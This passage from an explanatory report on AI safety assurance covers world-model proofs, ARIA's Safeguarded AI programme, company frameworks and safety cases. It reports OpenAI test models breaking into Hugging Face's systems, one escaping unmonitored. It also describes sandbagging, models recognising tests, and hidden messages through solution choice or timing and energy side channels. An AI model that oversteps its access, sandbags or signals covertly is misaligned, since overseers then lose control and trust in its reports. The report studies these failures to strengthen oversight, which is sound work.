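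Level 4 also has a gap, because even a perfect theory of physics would not tell developers whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which developers have to learn from data. Level 3 relies on auditors, who will probably find it easier to correct a wrong equation than to notice a missing one. Developers can mix the levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

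### Allowing for what the model leaves open

A world model does not have to make exact predictions. If developers can assign probabilities to several models, the verifier can take all of them into account, much as the Bayesian guardrail does with its theories. If they have no basis for assigning probabilities, the model can contain a set of possibilities, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for each one. Infra-Bayesianism is one way to formalize this.

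Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such sets for human behaviour because no model that people can understand predicts it accurately. Suppose a car takes 1.5 seconds to pass a pedestrian standing 6 metres from its path. The model allows pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. She can cover at most 4.5 metres in that time, so the car will not hit her whatever she does.

This is a deliberate overestimate, because most pedestrians will not run towards the car, so the car must sometimes slow down for people who would have stayed where they were. The set also leaves out anyone who moves faster than the assumed limit. A rider on an electric scooter at 7 metres per second could cover 10.5 metres and reach the car's path. If the designers had not thought of scooters, the proof would not apply to this rider. They could raise the limit to 7 metres per second for everyone,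 but the car would then have to keep much further away from every pedestrian.

The remaining method is to check the model while the system runs. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup system takes over if they disagree. The backup is necessary because switching off the main controller could be dangerous, for example in a moving car. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety, rather than prove that the main controller will always be safe.

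### The chance of an error at each step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate what a proof is worth if the world model may be wrong. Suppose the proof shows that a system will meet its specification for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most e of being wrong at each step. The model is then right at every step, and the specification holds in the real world, with a probability of at least

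(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A car that makes ten decisions a second would reach 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. The other 63% is the probability that the proof may no longer apply. It is not the probability of an accident, because many errors in a model do no harm.

To raise the figure to 99% over 1,000 steps, developers would have to reduce e to about 1 in 100,000. They could also keep e at 0.001 and prove safety for only ten steps at a time, which also gives 99%. But over a hundred such periods, or 1,000 steps, the figure falls back to 37% unless the developers find and correct errors in the model between periods.

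Developers have to estimate e by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, because the proof takes the model as given. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 steps in a row without an error to support an upper limit of 0.001 on e, and 300,000 to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. These limits would apply to future steps only if those steps resembled the tested ones.

A capable AI system may also choose situations in which its model is wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that promises a high reward, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. An error rate measured in the corridor would greatly underestimate the model's errors when the robot looks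 for shortcuts. Delgrange suggests that the verifier should mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has better evidence about them.

A cautious model makes e smaller. The claim that pedestrians move at less than 3 metres per second will be wrong less often than the claim that they walk at 1.4 metres per second. Designers can therefore trade precision for reliability, as long as the verifier can still prove something useful with the vaguer model.

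### What the Mars proof covered

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann quotes and answers, doubts that this will work for the most serious risks from AI. He compares the proposal with the software check for the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers guaranteed that the lander's onboard program would run as designed, without failing from bugs. They did not guarantee the landing itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have made the program fail.

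Dickson concludes that proofs will apply at best to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and only over short periods. He adds that even a good model needs detailed data about the present state of whatever it describes, which developers often cannot get.

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model but distinguishes soundness from completeness. A *sound* model contains only true statements, while a *complete* one contains every true statement. A sound model might include a bound, such as that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can support that bound without knowing the starting position of every molecule. The proof about the car and the pedestrian uses the same kind of model.

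The distinction answers Dickson's objection that a model would need complete data, but it doesn't show that developers can build a sound model of a complicated setting or tell when they have done so. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between ball and rubber was hard to model, but a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The example shows that rough models can be useful, but a safety proof needs a proved limit on the model's error, which Ammann acknowledges this one lacked.

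Dickson also thinks proponents are promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann replies that a guarantee can be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component will exceed 15 degrees. Ammann's reply fits the original definition, which allows probabilistic limits as well as absolute proofs.

### Proofs about biology

The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a cautious limit. Dickson objects that predicting how dangerous a new virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

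Ammann thinks a much smaller calculation would be enough to rule out infection. A virus has to get into human cells, so the verifier could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of those cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. A virus with 30 proteins and a list of 3,000 surface proteins would give 90,000 pairs to check. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

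This example shows how an overestimate can replace an impossible prediction, although Ammann says the full system she has in mind is beyond present capabilities. It also shows how narrow the resulting claim can be, since the proof would cover only infection by a virus, while the original specification also includes toxic chemicals and other substances that damage human health. A toxin might cause harm without entering a cell in the way the model describes.

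Steve Omohundro, another contributor to the original paper, gives a different answer in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. The machine would not make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought of, because that sequence would not be on the list. But if the board had approved a sequence without recognising its danger, the machine would make it, and the proof would still be correct. This approach would also delay every useful new sequence until the board approved it.

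People would also need to know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that it may have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie the proof to the machine, but agrees that people would then have to trust the hardware.

### Whether other strategies need fewer assumptions

Proponents also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. They add that if no model is accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, there is presumably no other way to ensure that it does.

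The point about openness is persuasive, but some other strategies may depend on assumptions that are easier to justify. For example, keeping a system away from DNA machines altogether requires much less knowledge of biology than proving that it will use them safely.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that accurate world models must be possible if AI is as dangerous as people fear, because a system would need such a model to carry out complicated harmful plans. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a verifier has to consider every route relevant to the specification.

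Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper was drafted but declined to become a co-author. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he says that advocates use closed, well-understood settings to discuss feasibility but talk about general AI when they explain why the work matters. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and would like to see a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and researchers had only begun to test its ideas.

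Ammann thinks the approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and other areas with a solid scientific basis, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify formally. She also restricts it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could do so might cause harm through a mechanism that no existing world model contains.

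Even a correct answer from a contained AI system could carry a hidden message. If a problem has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the system can convey up to 10 bits of information by choosing among them. Ammann would have the verifier prove that the solution is unique, so that the system could only give it or decline to answer. A reader pointed out that the system might also send signals through the time or energy it uses. The proof would still be valid, but it would not cover those channels.

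### Noticing that the model is wrong

A good monitor could make up for many of the gaps in a world model. In the earlier calculation, the model had a 0.001 chance of error at each step. If a monitor caught 99% of the errors in time and the backup always worked, the chance of an uncaught error would fall to 0.00001 per step, and the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to 99%.

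The 99% figure is hard to justify because engineers can test a monitor only on surprises they have thought of or come across, and it may do worse on others. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who says "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because it would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty.

A monitor can track only a limited set of features, so it cannot detect a difference that those features leave out. If a car's monitor records positions and speeds but not the grip of the tyres, an icy road will look normal until the car tries to brake. Adding a measure of grip solves that problem, but there may be other features that nobody has thought to add.

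Ammann replies that the specification can be narrow. It can list the conditions a particular system must avoid, and the verifier can check whether the backup can recover from the current state. This makes the task easier, but the proof that the backup can recover also depends on a model. On ice, the backup may fail for the same reason as the main controller.

Monitoring is still useful when a safety guarantee is conditional, because even an imperfect monitor can help check whether the conditions still hold. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says that nobody would need it if they really had a guarantee. That would be true only of an unconditional guarantee.

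Delgrange accepts that no world model can anticipate every new situation and proposes that agents build new models as they go. If a robot finds a corridor unexpectedly blocked, a language model would write a small program describing the new situation. A verifier would check the program for inconsistencies, and the robot would act, observe the results and revise the program. This would let an agent fill gaps in its world model, though usually only after encountering what was missing. The work is a research proposal without experimental results, and a program with no inconsistencies can still describe the corridor wrongly.

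### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funding body. Its founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed building a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would fully understand the consequences of another system's actions and keep it within agreed limits. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped success would help persuade the world to use the most powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

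In April 2025 ARIA had nine teams working on applications. Two were at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One planned to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid, where a lack of safety guarantees had kept operators from adopting this type of AI. The other was to check AI systems that manage business processes.

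That November, ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI models and moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon be able to do much of the work he had planned for the specialised ones.

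ARIA also later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk systems openly available. The programme's strategy had depended on this assumption about the AI industry, which a proof about a power grid would not have included.

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

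The existing projects on physical systems continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with companies to test applications. The first plan promised to demonstrate a system in everyday use with a proved limit on harm, but ARIA does not mention one. By August 2026, ARIA was inviting further proposals in quarterly rounds and expected to fund only a few.

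Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. ARIA's change of plan partly supports him, since ARIA expects general AI systems to supply much of the technical skill, while the new tools are meant to help people with the rest. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants software that shows human auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It could find omissions that a proof checker would miss, but the auditors would still have to recognise which ones matter.

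Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start than biology because a program's instructions are already formal, and because a US military research programme showed ten years ago that verified software could be much harder to attack. But programs run on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals is useful here because it funds teams to attack critical components as well as teams to build and verify them, and the attackers do not have to stay within the designers' model.

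## How do AI companies' safety frameworks treat risks they have not listed?

The companies that build the most capable AI models release them without the kind of proofs ARIA has been funding. They rely on *company safety frameworks*, published policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. A framework typically lists a few dangers and sets out what the company will do when a model becomes capable of causing them.

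### How a capability threshold works

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company has said it will require particular safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

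Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores they chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results, can ask for more evidence, and judges whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

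If a new model were extremely good at manipulating financial markets, which none of the three categories covers, OpenAI would have no threshold, test or specific safeguards for that ability. General precautions, such as watching for misuse, might still limit the damage, but OpenAI would not have chosen them with this danger in mind.

A safety framework that tests models for a list of dangerous capabilities can miss a danger because the list omits it, the test fails to detect the capability, or the model is too capable for the test to measure.

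### Dangers that are missing from the list

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. Someone must be able to describe how AI could lead to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must also be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An unforeseen risk fails the first condition by definition.

A well-known danger can fail OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable. In 2025 OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of tracked risks, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It made them a Research Category, which means it studies the danger but sets no threshold for it.

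OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether in the same revision. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through rules for users and investigations of misuse. Persuasion therefore still had some safeguards, but no threshold at which OpenAI would have to strengthen them.

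*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Nine companies scored 0% on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%.

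A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54% overall. It would score only 10% on finding unknown risks before release, the highest score any of the frameworks received on that criterion. Frameworks did somewhat better on their provisions for after release. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its plans to add newly discovered dangers to its assessments, although this process starts only when a model can carry out a complete threat scenario.

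Some companies left dangers out of their frameworks on the grounds that too little was known about them, though this does not show that the dangers are small. Cohere, for example, excluded the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves without human control because, it said, research into how likely this was had not matured.

The scores describe written commitments. A company may search for unknown risks without having promised to, or it may break its promises. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, though its framework committed it to sharing such results. The criteria cover whether a framework describes a process, but not how good the process is, and the raters had to interpret vague wording. The raters scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. The researchers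 worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

A score of zero is still informative, because companies can easily write a commitment to look for unknown risks. OpenAI made one in its first framework, from 2023, setting up a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk and admitting that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says only that it will review its categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

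### Capabilities that a test misses

Even when a danger is on the list, the test for it may not work. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. To get closer to the real limit, the company tests versions of the model that rarely refuse a request and gives them the best tools available. A model may also *sandbag*, or perform worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI says it would then try to overcome the sandbagging or assume a cautiously high level of capability.

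Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that the test detects it 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. If the same figures applied independently to three dangers, a model that passed all three tests would still have about a 7% chance of having at least one of the capabilities.

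Most published safety tests look for dangers that people already understand. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 covered only known risks defined in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of such risks, and five covered familiar machine learning problems that safety tests usually ignore. Only two had designs that could reveal risks nobody had anticipated. One used language models to write large numbers of new tests, and the other let several models interact.

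### Tests that run out of range

A test that works well on one generation of models may fail to measure the next. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

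METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but it has few long tasks to test this with. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and METR explained two months later that none takes more than 30 hours. If a model completes nearly all of them, the curve of its success rate against task length crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest task, and the estimate depends mostly on the shape METR assumed for the curve. Other reasonable curves already lower the estimates for recent models by up to 35%.

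A company that set a threshold at 100 hours could not use these tasks to tell whether a model had crossed it. A result of "at least 16 hours" would fit both a model that can work alone for two days and one that can do so for two months. The measure also applies mainly to software and research tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

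OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested Astra, a model it was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score does not show the limit of a model's ability, and OpenAI was also concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

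OpenAI's highest risk level is Critical, which it assigned to Astra in September 2026. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If one of these models is much more dangerous than the other, the rating does not show it.

### Whether companies should estimate the total risk

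In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI reviewed five companies' frameworks. They object that the companies identify individual risks without estimating the total. They compare managing these risks to crossing a minefield, where people should avoid the mines they can detect and get better at detecting mines, but also need some way to avoid the mines they can't yet detect. They found that companies do best at avoiding the risks they can detect and almost entirely neglect protecting against those they can't.

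They want each company to estimate the probabilities that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, that its tests miss one, and that its safeguards fail. They also want it to add these up, state how much risk it will accept, and stop if the total exceeds that. The 7% in the earlier example is a small part of such a calculation. None of the five frameworks provided for estimating any probabilities.

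Critics find OpenAI's 2023 commitment to look for unknown risks "as they emerge" unsatisfactory, since a danger can cause harm before anyone identifies it. They also criticise Anthropic's promise to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. In the same policy, Anthropic said it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments.

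Companies could estimate some of these numbers. For example, they could train a model to have a capability and hide it, then count how often their testers find it. The chance of a danger nobody has thought of is much harder to estimate, and it is the term that Ord and colleagues could not supply in their formula. A company could pick a convenient figure. Collman and colleagues accept that the figure may be a guess but argue that publishing it would let others challenge it. They expect an honest total to be unacceptably high because they believe superintelligent AI would probably lead to disaster, though a reader who rejects that belief could still want to see the total.

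The main alternative is to revise the framework over time. Nobody could have written a complete list of dangers in 2023, so a company publishes the ones it knows about and adds others as it learns from tests and accidents. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry investigates accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into documented ones. This method works when the first accident is small enough to learn from. For a risk of human extinction, a company would need warning signs before the harm occurred.

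Revision can also make a framework weaker. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of a doubling in the recent pace of AI progress, but later removed the number. Neither company clearly explained why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had learned something or had made their promises easier to keep.

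### Acting before the answer is known

If tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can wait for evidence that the model is dangerous, or add safeguards until it has evidence that the model is not. Safeguards that could prevent a large enough loss are worth adding well before there is enough evidence to say that the model has probably crossed the threshold.

Anthropic added safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold that required them. Its policy at the time defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are increasingly strict sets of protections. Anthropic applied the third level, ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

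OpenAI did something similar with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, it said, before it had finished testing, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model acted on its own. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the stricter controls by 25 days.

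In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still planning the update when Astra did. OpenAI then paused much of the work but continued some training and testing under new controls. Whether it kept its commitment depends on when its new safeguards became adequate, which OpenAI was left to judge under the framework.

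This kind of precaution helps when tests for a listed risk are unreliable. It does not help with categories of risk that the framework leaves out, because a company takes the precaution only when it has asked about a danger and cannot rule it out.

Anthropic overhauled its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned much in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to AiNews, one lesson was that it had become harder to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

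The new version dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining this change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind with theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a plan for Anthropic's own safety work, and Risk Reports that outside experts may review. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic says one revision gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

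A Risk Report can cover a danger that has no threshold, and an outside reviewer may notice one that the company has missed. However, it is easier for outsiders to check whether a company has kept a promise to pause than whether a report is complete.

### The incidents of summer 2026

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that, for the test, it had made them less likely to refuse cyberattacks. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

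OpenAI had named most of this danger beforehand. Its list included cyberattacks, and it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The 2025 framework also mentions models that could get past monitoring or *sandboxing* (isolating a program from other systems). It lists the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction as a Research Category.

The weak point in this incident was where the safeguards applied, so it does not fit any of the three ways of getting past a threshold. The framework had a category for the danger, the tests had detected the capability, and the model was within their range. The framework required protection against a High model acting on its own when OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, but this model was taking a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated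 on internal use and the main training runs and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI's testing method also added to the danger, because it calls for capable models that rarely refuse and have good tools. A year earlier, Collman and colleagues had pointed out a related gap in Anthropic's policy, which had standards for deployment and security but none for training or development.

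Afterwards, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires monitoring of any reinforcement learning (training by reward) or test that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

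OpenAI also based a new test on the incident. The test gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced one known kind of misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about kinds that have not happened yet. OpenAI later held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

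Some of the later changes depend less on predicting what a model will do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company should train its most capable models without live internet access and should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Cutting a model off from the internet blocks every online attack on outside systems, including methods nobody has imagined, while the separation holds. The model usually needs more access once people use it for practical work, and OpenAI then has to rely more on the model behaving well.

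### Rules that reach beyond the list

European law goes further than most of the companies' own promises. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

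The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using what they know about the model and similar models, including past incidents. Their testing has to include open-ended work that could reveal unexpected behaviour, but a company can meet all these requirements without finding any other risks.

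OpenAI responds to such rules in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on identifying systemic risks and sets risk tiers for the same four dangers. OpenAI confirms that this framework covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category that the company removed from its Preparedness Framework. A danger can therefore be listed in one OpenAI document and not in the other.

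A threshold could also apply to general capability instead of a particular danger. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes OpenAI's proposal that leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past each new level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring the level partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first requirement would be that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough.

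Under such a rule, the model that was good at manipulating markets would face stricter safeguards once its general capability passed the threshold, even if nobody had thought about markets. But those safeguards might not suit that danger, and a specialised model could become dangerous while its general score was still low. OpenAI acknowledges that a measure of intelligence does not by itself show that people can control a model.

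## How can a theory admit its limits and keep its core claims?

OpenAI proposed a threshold for general capability but admitted that meeting it would not show whether people can control a model. Most theories of AI safety come with similar admissions. Some admissions make a theory more accurate, while others only make it harder to criticise. Either way, supporters usually want to keep the theory's *core claim*, the statement without which it would be a different theory.

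### Four ways to state a limit

After 60 clean tests, the hypothetical company could claim that its agent makes a harmful error in at most one task in 20. It could state the limits of this claim in four ways.

| What the company does | Restated claim |
|---|---|
| Narrows the scope | On tasks like those in the test, the agent makes a harmful error at most once in 20. |
| Lists its assumptions | If the agent behaves the same in use as in tests, and the testers noticed every harmful error, the rate is at most one in 20. |
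| Records a doubt | The rate is at most one in 20, but nobody has ruled out that the agent recognises tests. |
| Claims only a direction | The agent will do less harm with restricted access than with full access. |

Narrowing a claim makes it easier to defend, but it may no longer cover the tasks people care about. Turner and colleagues limited their theorem on power-seeking to optimal policies, which real systems rarely learn. Listing assumptions lets a theory keep its original numerical result, but someone else has to check whether the assumptions are true. Recording a doubt shows readers where the claim might fail, though they still have to decide how much it matters.

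A theory that claims only the direction of an effect avoids false precision. The company can be fairly sure that restricting access reduces harm, even if it doesn't know by how much. But this is little help to a regulator who has to decide whether the agent is safe enough, because that depends on how much harm remains.

### How a safety case records doubt

Developers can state limits in all four ways in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI has introduced. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of the most capable AI systems use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

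Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a strict version called Assurance 2.0. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they explain that a case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. They separate what a test measured from what people conclude from it. The company observed 60 tasks without a harmful error, but a separate step in the argument has to justify the conclusion that the agent is reliable.

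One way to judge this step is a measure proposed by I. J. Good, the logarithm of

P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

A reliable agent was about 20 times as likely as a careless one to pass all 60 tests. When an engineer pointed out that some careless agents might recognise a test, the ratio fell to 1.8, so the same results were much weaker evidence of reliability.

The engineer had found a *defeater*, a reason why a step in a safety case might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, recommends recording defeaters and their treatment in the case itself. Developers can refute a defeater with further argument and evidence, change the case, or accept the defeater as a *residual risk* if that risk is negligible. They can leave refuted defeaters in the case as commentary, so later readers know what the developers considered.

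*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists three kinds of remaining doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby's work: the reasoning may be incoherent, the evidence may be poor, or a step may be logically valid but unsound in the setting where people use the system. It adds doubts about outside conditions that developers cannot control, and suggests monitoring the safety case after release as one way to manage them.

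Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. Developers can aim for this but can't confirm that they have achieved it, because there may be defeaters they haven't foreseen. The requirement is still useful because it makes them look for reasons to doubt the case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing explicit counter-cases for the same purpose.

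Some engineers measure confidence by counting how many defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means 18 of 20 defeaters have been resolved. According to the paper, nobody has defined how much confidence should rise with each defeater resolved. A careless team that thinks of only three defeaters and resolves them all gets 3|3, which looks better than a thorough team's 18|20.

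Experience in aviation suggests that an unforeseen defeater is most likely to be a hazard that the safety requirements don't cover. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by failing to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute all failures of modern aircraft to the earlier step of checking that those requirements cover every hazard. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger an automatic flight control system.

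Bloomfield and Rushby say that guaranteed safe AI, the family of proposals for proving that a system is safe, explicitly addresses only three of the eight steps. They accept that the other five may be implicit, but think that identifying hazards, checking the requirements and writing the overall safety case are too important and prone to failure to leave unstated. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they call such proposals "speculative" and prefer to surround an AI system with simpler safeguards that engineers understand better.

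### What each assumption costs

Suppose a safety case depends on five assumptions, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. The chance that at least one is false cannot be greater than the sum of the separate doubts, so

P(all five hold) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

This limit applies however the assumptions are related. If they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as high as 95% if the assumptions were all true or all false together. Assessors rarely know how the assumptions are related, so 75% is the cautious figure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this kind of worst-case addition as one way to combine doubts.

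Both 75% and 77% leave out defeaters that nobody has thought of. A 10% chance of one would reduce the lower limit to 65% and the figure for independent assumptions to about 70%. The assessors cannot calculate this chance, but any chance above zero lowers both figures.

The loss of confidence can change the company's decision. With the values in its original table, full access is better only if the agent is more than about 94% likely to be reliable. Suppose the safety case shows that the agent is reliable if all five assumptions hold, and that it has an even chance of being reliable if any of them fails. With 75% confidence that all five hold, the company's confidence in the agent is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5%, so it should restrict access. To justify full access without counting the chance that the agent is reliable despite a failed assumption, the company would need about 99% confidence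 in each assumption.

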